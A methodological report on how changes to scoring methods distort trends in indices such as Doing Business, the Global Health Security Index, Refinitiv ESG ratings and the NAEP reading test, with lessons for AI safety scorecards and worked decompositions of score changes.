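The Bank brought in two finance researchers from the University of Alberta to investigate Romer's original charge. For the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions, they compared the original questionnaires for Chile and 12 other economies with the Bank's database, then recalculated the scores by hand. Both the data and the scores matched. Morck and Shou (2018) concluded in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* that nobody had manipulated the data.

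They also tested whether the revisions had hit Chile unusually hard. The new credit checklists cut its score on that topic from 68.8 to 50.0, but the new measure of insolvency law raised another from 31.5 to 47.0. The overall effects were close to the average for all countries:

| Edition | Chile's score, old and new method | Average score, old and new method |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72.8, 71.8 | 61.2, 60.3 |
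| 2016 | 71.9, 70.9 | 61.1, 60.0 |
| 2017 | 71.2, 70.4 | 60.5, 60.2 |

These figures are good evidence against a plot to single out Chile, but they don't show that the revisions left its rank unchanged. In the 2016 edition, the new methods lowered Chile's score slightly less than the average country's, yet re-scoring moved it down seven places. A country's rank depends on the few countries with similar scores, so a revision that helps those countries can lower its rank without changing its position relative to the world average.

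Bank staff gave Morck and Shou a reasonable justification for each revision, but the two were more critical of the combined effect. A government could no longer show that a higher rank reflected its reforms, and a government whose institutions had deteriorated could blame the method. They suggested publishing a second, stable set of scores and ranks under another name, using only components that had not changed. New concerns would get their own indicators. For example, a separate indicator on the treatment of women would have kept the three topics the Bank altered in 2017 comparable with earlier years.

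In its response, *Informe sobre la integridad de los indicadores de Facilidad para hacer negocios* (2018), World Bank management agreed to change existing methods at most once every five years, to wait three years between piloting a new method and using it in the scores, and to recalculate earlier data for new components. Management resisted the stable ranking because it would have left out ten valuable sets of measures, including everything on trade. That is a good reason to keep the main ranking, but it is a weak argument against publishing a stable ranking alongside it.

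### Altered data and the end of the index

Doing Business ended because of a different problem, irregularities in its data. In August 2020 the World Bank suspended the report because of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and promised to correct the figures of the countries most affected (World Bank, *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement*, 2020). It later hired the law firm WilmerHale, for which Varghese and Stark investigated improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

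Morck and Shou could not have found any of this in their audit of Chile's scores, because they checked only the three editions before 2018. The 2018 edition had been out for eight months when they reported.

According to the Press Herald, WilmerHale concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to change China's data. China ranked 85th shortly before publication. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes press accounts of an attempt to raise China's rank by including Hong Kong's data in its scores. When that failed, staff changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights for credit and paying taxes, and China ranked 78th in the published edition.

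Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. In October 2021 the IMF's board said the evidence it had reviewed did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

The World Bank (2021) announced on 16 September that it was discontinuing the report. Romer, in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, took the findings as proof that he had been right to worry that the rankings were easy to manipulate. The findings support that general concern, but they involve other countries and other editions, so they are not evidence that anyone had targeted Chile.

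### Who controls the revisions

The attempt to include Hong Kong shows how similar the two problems are. If the Bank had adopted a general rule that combined territories like Hong Kong with their countries, China's rank might have risen without anyone altering a figure. An auditor comparing questionnaires with published scores would then have found nothing wrong.

Sandefur and Wadhwa doubted that the Bank's staff could have been unaware of how new measures would likely affect particular countries. If an innocent revision had put Chile first, they argued, the staff would surely have looked at it again. This kind of selective checking can bias a ranking even if everyone involved is honest. One remedy is to commit to a method before seeing the results, which is hard for an index team that already knows roughly how each country will score.

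The Bank lent money to many of the governments it ranked, which made the problem worse. A publisher of AI scorecards that takes money from developers, or advises them, faces similar pressure when it revises its criteria. The five-year rule and the three-year pilots would at least have made it harder to adopt a new method in response to one country's complaint. They could not have stopped staff from altering data days before publication. To prevent that, the Bank needed separate controls over who could change a figure and why.

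Business Ready, the Bank's replacement for Doing Business, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores countries on ten topics and on three broader pillars: their regulations, their public services and how efficiently the system works in practice. The Bank no longer publishes an overall ranking, but it publishes the detailed data behind the scores and a manual of its procedures so that outsiders can reproduce the results. Anyone can still rank countries by averaging the scores, but the Bank no longer has a single headline number for governments to lobby over. It planned to add many more economies in later editions, so comparing averages between editions will require using the same countries in each.

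## Re-scoring past years: health security and ESG ratings

When the World Bank revised Doing Business, it recalculated the scores for the previous year. A publisher can also re-score every earlier edition by applying the new criteria to the old evidence. The publishers of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index have done this openly. Refinitiv, a financial data company that rates other companies, overwrote its old scores, sometimes without announcing it.

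### Health security: 2019 scored twice

The GHS Index rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of disease. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021), by the research company that gathers the evidence, sets out what changed in the second edition:

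| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 140 | 171 |
| Weights of the six categories | set by experts | equal |
| Detection category | 4 indicators | 6 indicators, including contact tracing |
| Plans that cover only one disease | no separate score | partial credit on some questions |

The experts had given less weight to health systems and to the risk environment, which includes political stability. Economist Impact switched to equal weights because the pandemic had shown that both were very important, and because experts were still changing their minds about which capacities matter most.

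The researchers then answered the new questions for 2019, using only information that was public by the end of that year, and recalculated every country's score and rank. The index relies entirely on public sources, such as laws, so they could still look up the evidence from 2019, which wouldn't have been possible if it had relied on interviews.

The original 2019 report gave an average score of 40.2. GHS Index's *Global preparedness* gives a 2021 average of 38.9 and puts the increase since 2019 at 0.1, so the re-scored 2019 average must be about 38.8. The new method therefore lowered the 2019 average by about 1.4 points, and comparing the two published reports would show a fall of 1.3 points even though countries had, on average, hardly changed.

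It is harder to tell how far individual countries moved. The United States and the United Kingdom ranked first and second in the original 2019 edition, and both scored lower in 2021. The GHS Index website attributes this to the updated framework but also lists real losses, such as weaker British scores on cross-border agreements, without showing how much each contributed. The GHS Index's *Behind the Scores* reports that New Zealand, Lithuania, Chile and Georgia improved their "global rankings by as many as 12 points". It is unclear whether they gained places or points, and whether they are being compared with the original or the re-scored 2019 ranking. Readers have to check the index's spreadsheet, which contains the re-scored 2019 data.

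### Looking back from 2026

The 2026 edition, the Africa Health Security Index, covers 54 African countries and has 190 questions. NTI's *Methodology* (2026) calls re-scoring "backscoring". For most new questions, the researchers used only sources that they could guarantee were available in the year they were scoring. The averages come from GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026):

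| Category | 2019, re-scored | 2021, re-scored | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 21.6 | 21.9 | 31.1 |
| Detection and reporting | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.2 |
| Rapid response | 28.1 | 32.5 | 43.9 |
| Health system | 23.6 | 24.3 | 37.5 |
| Commitments to international norms | 44.4 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| Risk environment | 44.7 | 43.1 | 41.4 |
| Overall | 31.0 | 32.4 | 41.5 |

The researchers also rescaled all three years to the 54 African countries, so these scores are not comparable with those in the global editions.

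Twelve questions were revised after the research had started, too late for the usual method. For four of them, the researchers worked backwards from the 2026 evidence. If a country had a capacity in 2026, they looked up when it began. If not, they assumed the country had also lacked it in 2019 and 2021.

This shortcut can detect gains but not losses. One of the four questions is whether a country has a body that coordinates work on diseases spread by animals. A country that closed such a body in 2023 would score zero in all three years, although its score should have fallen. The GHS Index summary reports such losses on another question, where 18 African countries no longer showed evidence of commitments to improve their pandemic capacity.

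The resulting bias is small here. If the weights are even at every level of the index, the four questions make up about 1% of the overall score, so they can't explain much of a 9.1-point rise. In a scorecard with 30 or 40 indicators, taking the same shortcut on four of them could create a trend by itself.

### High scores and COVID-19 deaths

A consistent series of scores may still be a poor guide to the outcomes readers care about. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares countries' scores on the index with their COVID-19 deaths per million people in the early months of the pandemic. The correlation was weak but positive, at 0.31, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. For the Joint External Evaluation, another measure of preparedness, the correlation with deaths was 0.37. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with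 each other, so close agreement between ratings does not prove that either one predicts outcomes.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* bases its conclusion on members of the OECD, most of which are rich countries. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most of the published tests.

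One reply is that these tests came too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between their scores and death rates was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

Another reply is that well-prepared countries count their dead more completely and have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts for both, while holding income constant. Three hundred days after a country's first case, each additional 10% on the index went with:

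| Measure of deaths | Difference in death rate | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Adjusted for incomplete records | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Adjusted for age as well | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The later studies are more favorable to the index, but their results depend on choices researchers made after the deaths had occurred. Goldschmidt's correlation changed sign within about a year, so whether it is positive or negative depends on the end date chosen.

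The publishers also reply that they never meant the index to predict outcomes. Economist Impact cautioned in 2021 that it measures capacities, and that political decisions and chance also affect what happens in an outbreak. That is reasonable, but there would be little point in measuring capacities that didn't help in an outbreak. The publishers seem to accept this, because they also state in their 2026 report that most countries with higher scores had lower pandemic mortality.

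The re-scored 2019 figures can't settle the dispute, because a fair test of prediction has to use the scores published in October 2019. NTI's *Global Health Security Index International Panel of Experts 2021 Meetings* (2021) reports that in April 2021 the index's expert panel discussed the new framework and weights while also assessing how the 2019 scores compared with real outcomes. If the re-scored figures match pandemic outcomes better, this may be because the experts already knew which countries had coped badly.

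### Two downloads of the same history

Refinitiv's ratings cover companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practice, and investors use them to choose shares. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, downloaded the scores for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018, and downloaded the same years again in September 2020. The two versions had 29,828 scores in common, each for one company in one year. The companies' conduct in those years could not have changed between the downloads, but the scores had:

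| Comparison of the two versions | Result |
|---|---|
| Median change in overall score | −18% |
| Median change in environmental score | −44% |
| Median change in social score | −16% |
| Median change in governance score | −7% |
| Scores that moved to a different tenth of the ranking | 59% |
| Scores that moved by two tenths or more | 16% |
| Top-tenth scores that were in the top tenth both times | 70% |
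| Companies with a different direction of change in at least one year | 62% |

In *Discussion of “Rewriting History II”*, a commentary on an earlier draft, Liang (2021) puts the share of scores that fell at 87%. The last row of the table matters most for trends. For more than half of the companies, in at least one year, whether the score rose, fell or stayed level depended on when the reader downloaded the data.

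Refinitiv attributed the differences to a new method, which it introduced on 6 April 2020 and announced nine days later. The new method weighted each measure by its importance to the company's industry. It also gave no points for missing answers to yes-or-no questions, which had previously earned half a point.

The second change alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, answers yes to six of ten questions and leaves four blank, while Birch answers yes to seven and no to three. Alder leads 8 to 7 under the old rule, but Birch leads 7 to 6 under the new one. Refinitiv wanted to encourage companies to disclose more. Applying the new rule to past years keeps the scores consistent over time, but it can't change how much companies disclosed in those years.

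### A link with share prices that appeared later

Investors who buy ESG ratings often hope that highly rated companies will earn higher returns. To test this, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared the average of each company's environmental and social scores with its share returns over a later 12-month period, controlling for size, finances, country, industry and year.

| Version of the scores | Extra annual return for each additional point | t-statistic |
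|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 0.001 percentage points | 0.06 |
| September 2020 | 0.031 percentage points | 2.43 |

A t-statistic above about 2 usually counts as evidence of a real relationship. With the rewritten scores, a company scoring one standard deviation above the average appears to have returned 0.94 percentage points more a year. Both tests used the same share returns. No investor could have earned the extra return by following the ratings, because the rewritten scores did not exist at the time.

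Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect that commercial incentives shaped the rewriting of past scores. Investors pay for these ratings, so a provider gains if its scores seem to predict returns. They also found that companies whose shares did well in a given year tended to receive more favourable revisions to that year's environmental and social scores.

This evidence doesn't establish a motive. Revisions to the overall score had no such link with returns, and the downloads lacked the detail to show which part of the new method was responsible. Hindsight could have the same effect without any intent, because whoever set the industry weights in 2020 could already know which issues had become important in each industry, as the health experts knew about COVID-19.

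There is good reason to doubt that ESG ratings are linked to stock returns. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) examined more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries from 2001 to 2020, using ratings from seven providers, and found very little evidence that the ratings were related to returns.

### Changes without an announcement

Refinitiv had announced the new method, but scores also changed when no new method had been introduced. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner downloaded the scores for the same years twice more, on 9 February and 23 March 2021, and 86% of them had changed in those six weeks. Most of the changes were small, and at least 98% of the scores in the top tenth stayed there. But the average score of the mining company Petropavlovsk for 2011 to 2016 dropped from 30.8 to 6.9, which the researchers link to deleted data.

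The underlying data had changed for only 6% of the company-years, so most of the revisions came from how Refinitiv combined the data. The researchers consider this consistent with their suspicion about incentives, because such changes are harder for outsiders to check. Many of the small changes could also be innocent. Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks within an industry or country, so correcting one company's data can shift other companies' scores.

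Refinitiv broke its own policy, which is harder to excuse. In February 2021 it told users that only the five most recent years of scores could change, but it kept changing scores from as far back as 2011. In January 2021 it had begun selling an additional subscription to "point-in-time" data, which preserves scores as they stood on past dates.

### Why raters disagree

An investor who distrusts one provider's history might turn to another, but providers' ratings often conflict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six providers' ESG ratings of 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

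To find out why, they sorted the providers' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weights that best reproduced each provider's ratings. They then divided the difference between any two ratings of a company into three parts:

difference in rating = scope + measurement + weights

| Source of disagreement | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | only one provider counts lobbying | 38% |
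| Measurement | one judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Weights | both cover labour practices, but one gives them more weight | 6% |

The scope part comes from the categories that only one of the two providers covers. The measurement part is the difference that remains on the categories they share when both providers are given the same weights, so it can only come from the category scores. The weights part is the remainder.

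Weights had little effect even where providers had quite different priorities. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and remuneration, while Moody's ESG gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Weights still accounted for only 10% of the disagreement between the two.

The shares depend on the method. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement, though weights still played a minor role. The shares also vary between pairs of raters, and weights reached 22% for Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, which cover most of the same categories. The 6% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to AI scorecards. For example, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagreed over Google DeepMind and Meta mainly because their scopes differed.

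The finding does show how much a reweighting test can miss. The test holds every indicator's value fixed, so a ranking could stay the same under thousands of random weightings and still change if other people scored the same evidence.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that scorers' errors are partly systematic. A company that does well with a provider in one category tends to do well with the same provider in others, even after allowing for the company and the category. This "rater effect" explains about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may arise because providers assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so that an analyst's general opinion of a company affects every score.

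### What re-scoring needs

To re-score an edition later, a publisher should save a dated copy of every document it uses, because companies rewrite their policies and governments take down web pages. If a document is missing, the publisher should leave the old score blank or show how much the document could change the result. Assuming that a practice never existed lowers the old score and makes later scores look like an improvement.

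Whether to use evidence that emerged later depends on what the indicator measures. Between November 2019 and February 2021, Refinitiv filled in many missing figures on companies' direct carbon emissions, and the total for 2011 to 2017 rose from 24.4 to 31.0 billion tonnes. The fuller figures, if accurate, are better for studying emissions, but they would be misleading in an indicator of transparency, because a company that disclosed its 2015 emissions in 2020 was not transparent about them in 2015.

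The publisher should also keep the original scores next to the re-scored ones and label each set with its date and method. UNDP's old reports, for example, preserve the Human Development Index figures that its recalculated series replace. Re-scored figures are better for following a trend, but testing whether the scores predicted anything requires the originals. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner could detect the rewriting only because they had old downloads to compare.

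To limit hindsight, raters should use only evidence available by a set cut-off date, because someone who knows that a company had a serious accident in 2026 may judge its 2024 safety policy more harshly. Hiding company names where possible and having each person score one indicator for all companies would help reduce the rater effect.

These precautions can't remove hindsight from the criteria, because publishers often revise criteria after learning what matters. Publishers can test hindsight's influence by scoring the old evidence with the new criteria and the new evidence with the old criteria. A company's improvement does not depend on the revision if it appears under both sets of criteria. If it appears under only one, the publisher should report both results.

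## Linking old and new tests: the US school assessment

School testers cannot re-score past years, because nobody can give a new reading test to the nine-year-olds of 1984. Instead, they have developed ways to link old tests to new ones, and they learned some of the hardest lessons from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. It reports results for the country, and in some subjects for states, but never for a single student or school. Its main purpose is to show whether achievement is rising or falling.

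### The reading scores of 1986

Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran NAEP for the government. Its 1986 reading results showed a sharp drop in 17-year-olds' scores since 1984. Haertel (2016) recounts in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that scores fell less at age 9 and rose slightly at age 13. Rothman (1988) reports in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's director called the drops "unbelievable". Results in NAEP's other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall in reading.

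ETS had changed a good deal about the assessment. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) set out plans for new age definitions, a new testing season and four subjects. In the 1986 booklets for ages 9 and 13, reading questions appeared alongside mathematics and science, whereas in 1984 they had appeared alongside writing. An outside panel chaired by Haertel found that students had also taken the test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more background questions (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). The gap between strong and weak readers had widened, so the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weak readers most.

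The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been too high. States had recently made it harder to graduate, which may have led more students to drop out. If the weakest 17-year-olds left school, the average score of those who remained would rise without anyone reading better, just as a scorecard's average rises when a low-scoring company is removed.

One panelist, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real. She thought schools had harmed weaker nine-year-olds by moving away from phonics, which teaches children to sound out words. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast. The existing data could not settle the argument, because the test had changed between the years being compared. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not estimate how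 much the new design had lowered the scores.

### Both tests in the same year

In 1988, ETS gave students both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test. Testers call this a bridge study. In the usual design, they assign students to the two versions at random. If the groups are large, they should be about equally able, so any clear difference between their average scores comes from the test. The analyst can then separate the two causes:

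effect of the new test = new version in 1988 − old version in 1988

real change, 1984 to 1986 = (new version in 1986 − old version in 1984) − effect of the new test

These invented scores show how it works:

| | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 290 | – | 290 |
| New version | – | 278 | 280 |

Scores appeared to fall by 12 points between 1984 and 1986. But in 1988, the new version of the test lowered scores by 10 points compared with the old one. If it had the same effect in 1986, the real fall was only 2 points. Students had made up this loss by 1988.

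In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) found a similar pattern in the real data. Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* their conclusion that reading performance had fallen slightly at all three ages by 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The changed test had therefore exaggerated the decline at ages 9 and 17 and hidden a small decline at age 13. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that students saw the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986.

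NAEP still left the 1986 results out of its published trend because nobody fully understood them. Without them, the trend showed 17-year-olds improving between 1984 and 1988, mostly because of gains by black students (Education Week, 1990). If ETS had published the original figures, readers would have seen scores collapse in 1986.

### Keeping the measure the same

The 1990 report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits the phrase to Albert Beaton, who led much of the ETS work, and calls it a guiding rule for NAEP. After 1986, testers understood that the measure includes the order of the questions and what students have to do before reaching them.

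The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs NAEP, applied the rule strictly in its long-term trend test. According to NCES's *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005), students received identical reading booklets in seven assessments between 1984 and 1999. Some mathematics and science booklets kept reading questions that no longer counted, to keep the context of the surrounding questions the same.

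A test that never changes goes out of date. NAEP's mathematics objectives from 1970 included using a slide rule, and by 2004 the science questions were so old that NAEP suspended its long-term trend in that subject. Since the early 1990s, NAEP has also run a main assessment with more modern content, but Haertel notes that the two assessments' trends do not quite match. In *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, Shepard (2022) argues that an unchanged test can miss progress on skills schools have only recently begun to teach. She recommends small, frequent revisions.

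In *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, Ho (2022) proposes replacing the shared questions gradually, so that scores stay comparable over any period of four to eight years. A consumer price index similarly replaces rotary phones with mobile phones, and statisticians call the general method chain-linking. The meaning of a given score may shift as a result, which Ho accepts partly because NAEP never reports scores for individuals. That defence is weaker for an AI scorecard, which gives every company its own score.

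### From paper to tablets

NAEP moved its reading and mathematics tests for grades 4 and 8 from paper to tablets in 2017. For each subject and grade, about 40,000 students took the test on paper and 150,000 took it on a tablet, with the choice made at random within each school (NCES (2018)). NAEP ran a similar study for grade 12 in 2019. Students did better on paper every time. The table gives the difference in the average share of correct answers, in percentage points:

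| Subject | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Reading | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Without a bridge study, NAEP would have reported these differences as a loss of ability. Instead, its analysts put the tablet scores on the paper scale. For grade 12, they did so by matching the mean and standard deviation of the two groups:

linked score = paper mean + paper standard deviation × (tablet score − tablet mean) ÷ tablet standard deviation

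This makes the two national averages equal by construction, so their agreement is no evidence that the link works. NCES therefore checked whether the 2017 link also held within each state. Of 208 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant difference between paper and tablet, when chance alone would produce about ten. Only two remained significant after NCES corrected for the number of comparisons. But in eight of the 21 cases, the paper results would have shown a different trend for the state, and in seven of those eight the tablet result was more favourable.

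In Louisiana, whose school superintendent had questioned the change, fourth graders averaged 211 in reading on tablets and an estimated 214 on paper. NCES had only about 500 paper tests per state in each subject and grade, too few to distinguish a 3-point difference from chance. That difference is nearly as large as the four-point rise in the national average for the same grade and subject between 1992 and 2019. A link that is accurate for the whole country can therefore be too imprecise for a single state.

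*Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12*, which covers about 930,000 NAEP students, finds that students' views of the difficulty did not consistently match the differences in their performance. Asking people whether a test has become harder therefore cannot replace a bridge study.

### Anchor items and the assumption behind them

NAEP usually links its tests through shared questions, called anchor items, without using a second group of students. Between 70% and 80% of the questions also appeared in the previous assessment. Suppose students in both years get 60% of the anchor items right. The earlier students also got 60% of the remaining questions right, but the later students get only 50% of the questions that replaced them. The analyst concludes that the two years' students are equally able and the new questions are harder, and adjusts the scores to compensate.

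Anchor items can link tests taken by students of different ability, but only if each item keeps its meaning and difficulty. The move to tablets violated that condition because the same question was harder on a screen. NAEP therefore relied on the random groups instead. This method allows the questions to differ but assumes that the groups are equally able.

Individual anchor items can also drift in difficulty. Analysts look for questions that have become easier or harder than the students' other answers would predict, and can treat each one as a different question in each year. In 1994, they did this for three of the 195 reading questions in the long-term trend test.

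An AI scorecard's anchor indicators can drift when a practice becomes a legal requirement. Suppose a scorecard has ten yes-or-no anchor indicators, and half the companies meet each one. A new law then requires two of the ten practices, all the companies comply, and nothing else changes. The average on the anchors rises:

(8 × 50% + 2 × 100%) ÷ 10 = 60%

If half the companies also meet the scorecard's new indicators, an analyst who trusts all ten anchors will conclude that the new indicators are harder than the old ones and raise everyone's score. But the eight anchors that aren't legal requirements show no change. The scorecard should record that companies have adopted the two required practices. However, meeting those two indicators used to be a sign of a careful company and now shows only that a company obeys the law, so the gain is not evidence of improvement on anything else.

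Companies can also learn what earns a point. NAEP never reuses a question that it has made public, but scorecard criteria are published so that companies will respond to them. A company might adopt the wording that graders look for without changing its practice, which would make the indicator easier to meet even though its text stayed the same.

School tests may have a similar problem. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a comparison of 26 states in which scores on the states' own tests rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores between 2003 and 2005. Schools may have prepared students for the familiar state tests, but the state tests may also have covered different skills from NAEP.

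A publisher should therefore stop using an indicator as an anchor once a law requires the practice or companies have learned a standard answer, even if the indicator still counts toward the score. NAEP could easily drop three of 195 questions, but dropping two of the transparency index's nine unchanged indicators would remove more than a fifth of them.

### Why companies should take both tests

A scorecard publisher could copy NAEP's design by grading five randomly chosen companies under the old criteria and five under the new ones. But companies differ too much, and there are too few of them. The 13 scores in the 2025 transparency index have a standard deviation of about 24 points. With a similar spread, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance difference between two groups of five, would be:

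24 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 15 points

Even if the new criteria made no difference, the two groups could easily differ by 15 points, almost as much as the 17-point fall in that index's average. The standard error of the difference between paper and tablet on NAEP's grade 12 mathematics test was only 0.29 percentage points.

Anchor indicators don't solve the problem. With ten companies, a single changed answer makes a yes-or-no indicator look 10 percentage points easier or harder, and the analyst can't tell whether the company or the indicator changed.

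However, a publisher can score every company under both sets of criteria, because a policy document stays the same no matter how often graders read it. This would be hard with students, who get tired and remember their answers. The difference between a company's two scores shows how much the new criteria affect that company, with no error from comparing different companies.

The publisher should report this difference for each company, because an average correction can be wrong for all of them. In the earlier example, a stricter whistleblowing checklist lowered Alder's score from 0.60 to 0.53. If Birch's policy already covers contractors, its score stays at 0.53. Adding the average loss of 0.035 to both scores would restore only half of what Alder lost and would raise Birch's score even though it had lost nothing.

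Scoring everyone twice doesn't remove grader error. A grader who has just applied the strict rule may read the lenient one more harshly, so the publisher should vary the order or use separate graders. The rest of the grading sheet can also affect scores, as the 1986 reading test suggests. If a few AI Safety Index reviewers in July 2026 had also graded from sheets without the new state laws, the institute could have seen whether the laws affected their judgement. The publisher must also keep collecting any evidence used only for the old criteria.

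Ho grades bridge studies as bronze, silver or gold. A bronze study puts a few old questions in the new test, a silver one gives both complete versions in the second year, and a gold one gives both versions in both years. For a scorecard, the gold design means re-scoring in both directions, as in the test for hindsight, and it can reveal a problem that the silver design would miss:

| Invented company | First edition | Second edition | Change |
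|---|---|---|---|
| Old criteria | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| New criteria | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Difference | 10 | 4 | |

The company may have concentrated on what the new criteria reward. The gap between its scores on the two scales has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so no single correction can convert one to the other. But the publisher can report its gain on each scale without converting anything.

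## What the cases share and how to make a trend claim

In nine of the cases so far, a publisher changed its method between two sets of scores. The table compares the change in the published figures with the change under a constant method, or with the closest approximation anyone has calculated.

| Scorecard | What changed | How the publisher handled it | Change as published | Change on a more constant method |
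|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 to July 2026 | two extra indicators, a partly new panel | printed each company's old grade beside the new one | xAI down 0.52 | down at least 0.51 in the five unchanged domains |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2024 to 2025 | 91 of 100 indicators, the companies, who wrote the reports | compared the companies in both editions and gave examples | average down 17.2 points | down 6.1 for the same nine companies, with the criteria still different |
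| SaferAI ratings, 2024 to 2025 | evidence, scale, detail of the criteria | explained the changes without re-scoring 2024 | Anthropic down from 2.2 out of 5 to 35% | not known |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2024 to 2026 | structure, weights, definitions | matched 14 indicators and did not compare total scores | no official comparison | topics covered per country up by 2.1 in the Global South and 2.9 in the Global North |
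| Human Development Index, 2006 and 2025 reports | indicators, formula, end points, data | recalculated earlier years | Costa Rica down from 0.841 to 0.833 | up from 0.720 in 2000 to 0.833 in 2023 |
| Doing Business, 2014 to 2016 editions | measures in several topics | re-scored the previous year at each revision | Chile down 14 places | down 2 places |
| Global Health Security Index, 2019 to 2021 | questions and weights | re-scored 2019 | average down 1.3 points | up 0.1 |
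| Refinitiv ESG ratings, 2018 and 2020 downloads | weights, treatment of missing answers | overwrote the old scores | scores for 2011 to 2017 down by a median of 18% | none, since both versions cover the same years |
| US school reading test, 1984 to 1986 | setting of the questions, test dates | gave students both versions in 1988 | sharp drop at age 17 | slight drop |

There is no rule of thumb for correcting a published trend. With a constant method, most of Chile's fall disappeared and the health security average rose instead of falling, but xAI's loss hardly changed. Ignoring every change that coincided with a revision would have worked for Chile, but it would have missed xAI's loss.

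How much anyone could learn depended largely on what the publisher had kept and was willing to re-score. None of the publishers of the three AI company scorecards has released a complete earlier edition re-scored under its new criteria, although much of the evidence still exists.

### Splitting a change in score

Suppose a company scores 60 in one edition and 50 in the next, after the publisher has tightened its criteria. The publisher has also applied the old criteria to the new evidence and the new criteria to the old evidence:

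| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Old evidence | 60 | 45 |
| New evidence | 66 | 50 |

The company's published score fell 10 points, even though the company gained 6 points on the old criteria and 5 on the new ones.

To split the fall into a part that comes from the company and a part that comes from the criteria, write S(evidence, criteria) for each score:

published change = S(new, new) − S(old, old) = 50 − 60 = −10

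Adding and subtracting S(new, old), which is 66, leaves the total the same but divides it in two:

practice effect = S(new, old) − S(old, old) = 66 − 60 = +6

criteria effect = S(new, new) − S(new, old) = 50 − 66 = −16

This calculation changes the evidence first and the criteria second. Adding and subtracting S(old, new) instead changes the criteria first:

criteria effect = S(old, new) − S(old, old) = 45 − 60 = −15

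practice effect = S(new, new) − S(old, new) = 50 − 45 = +5

Both versions add up to −10. They differ because the company's improvement is worth less under the new criteria. It may have met six more items on the old checklist, for example, one of which falls short of the stricter wording. The gap between the two answers is called the interaction:

interaction = 50 − 66 − 45 + 60 = −1

Neither cause alone accounts for that point. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares the problem to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A calculation that adds one ingredient at a time attributes the pleasure of the drink to whichever goes in last. The paper favours reporting the interaction separately, which here gives +6 for practice, −15 for criteria and −1 for the two together. These figures still depend on starting from the old edition. Starting from the new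 one gives +5, −16 and +1.

Another option is to average the results from the two orders, which gives a practice effect of +5.5 and a criteria effect of −15.5. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to banks' forecasts and shows that the parts always add up to the total change. With two causes, the rule assigns half of the one-point interaction to each. This equal split is a convention, and the four scores do not show that half of the interaction is due to the company.

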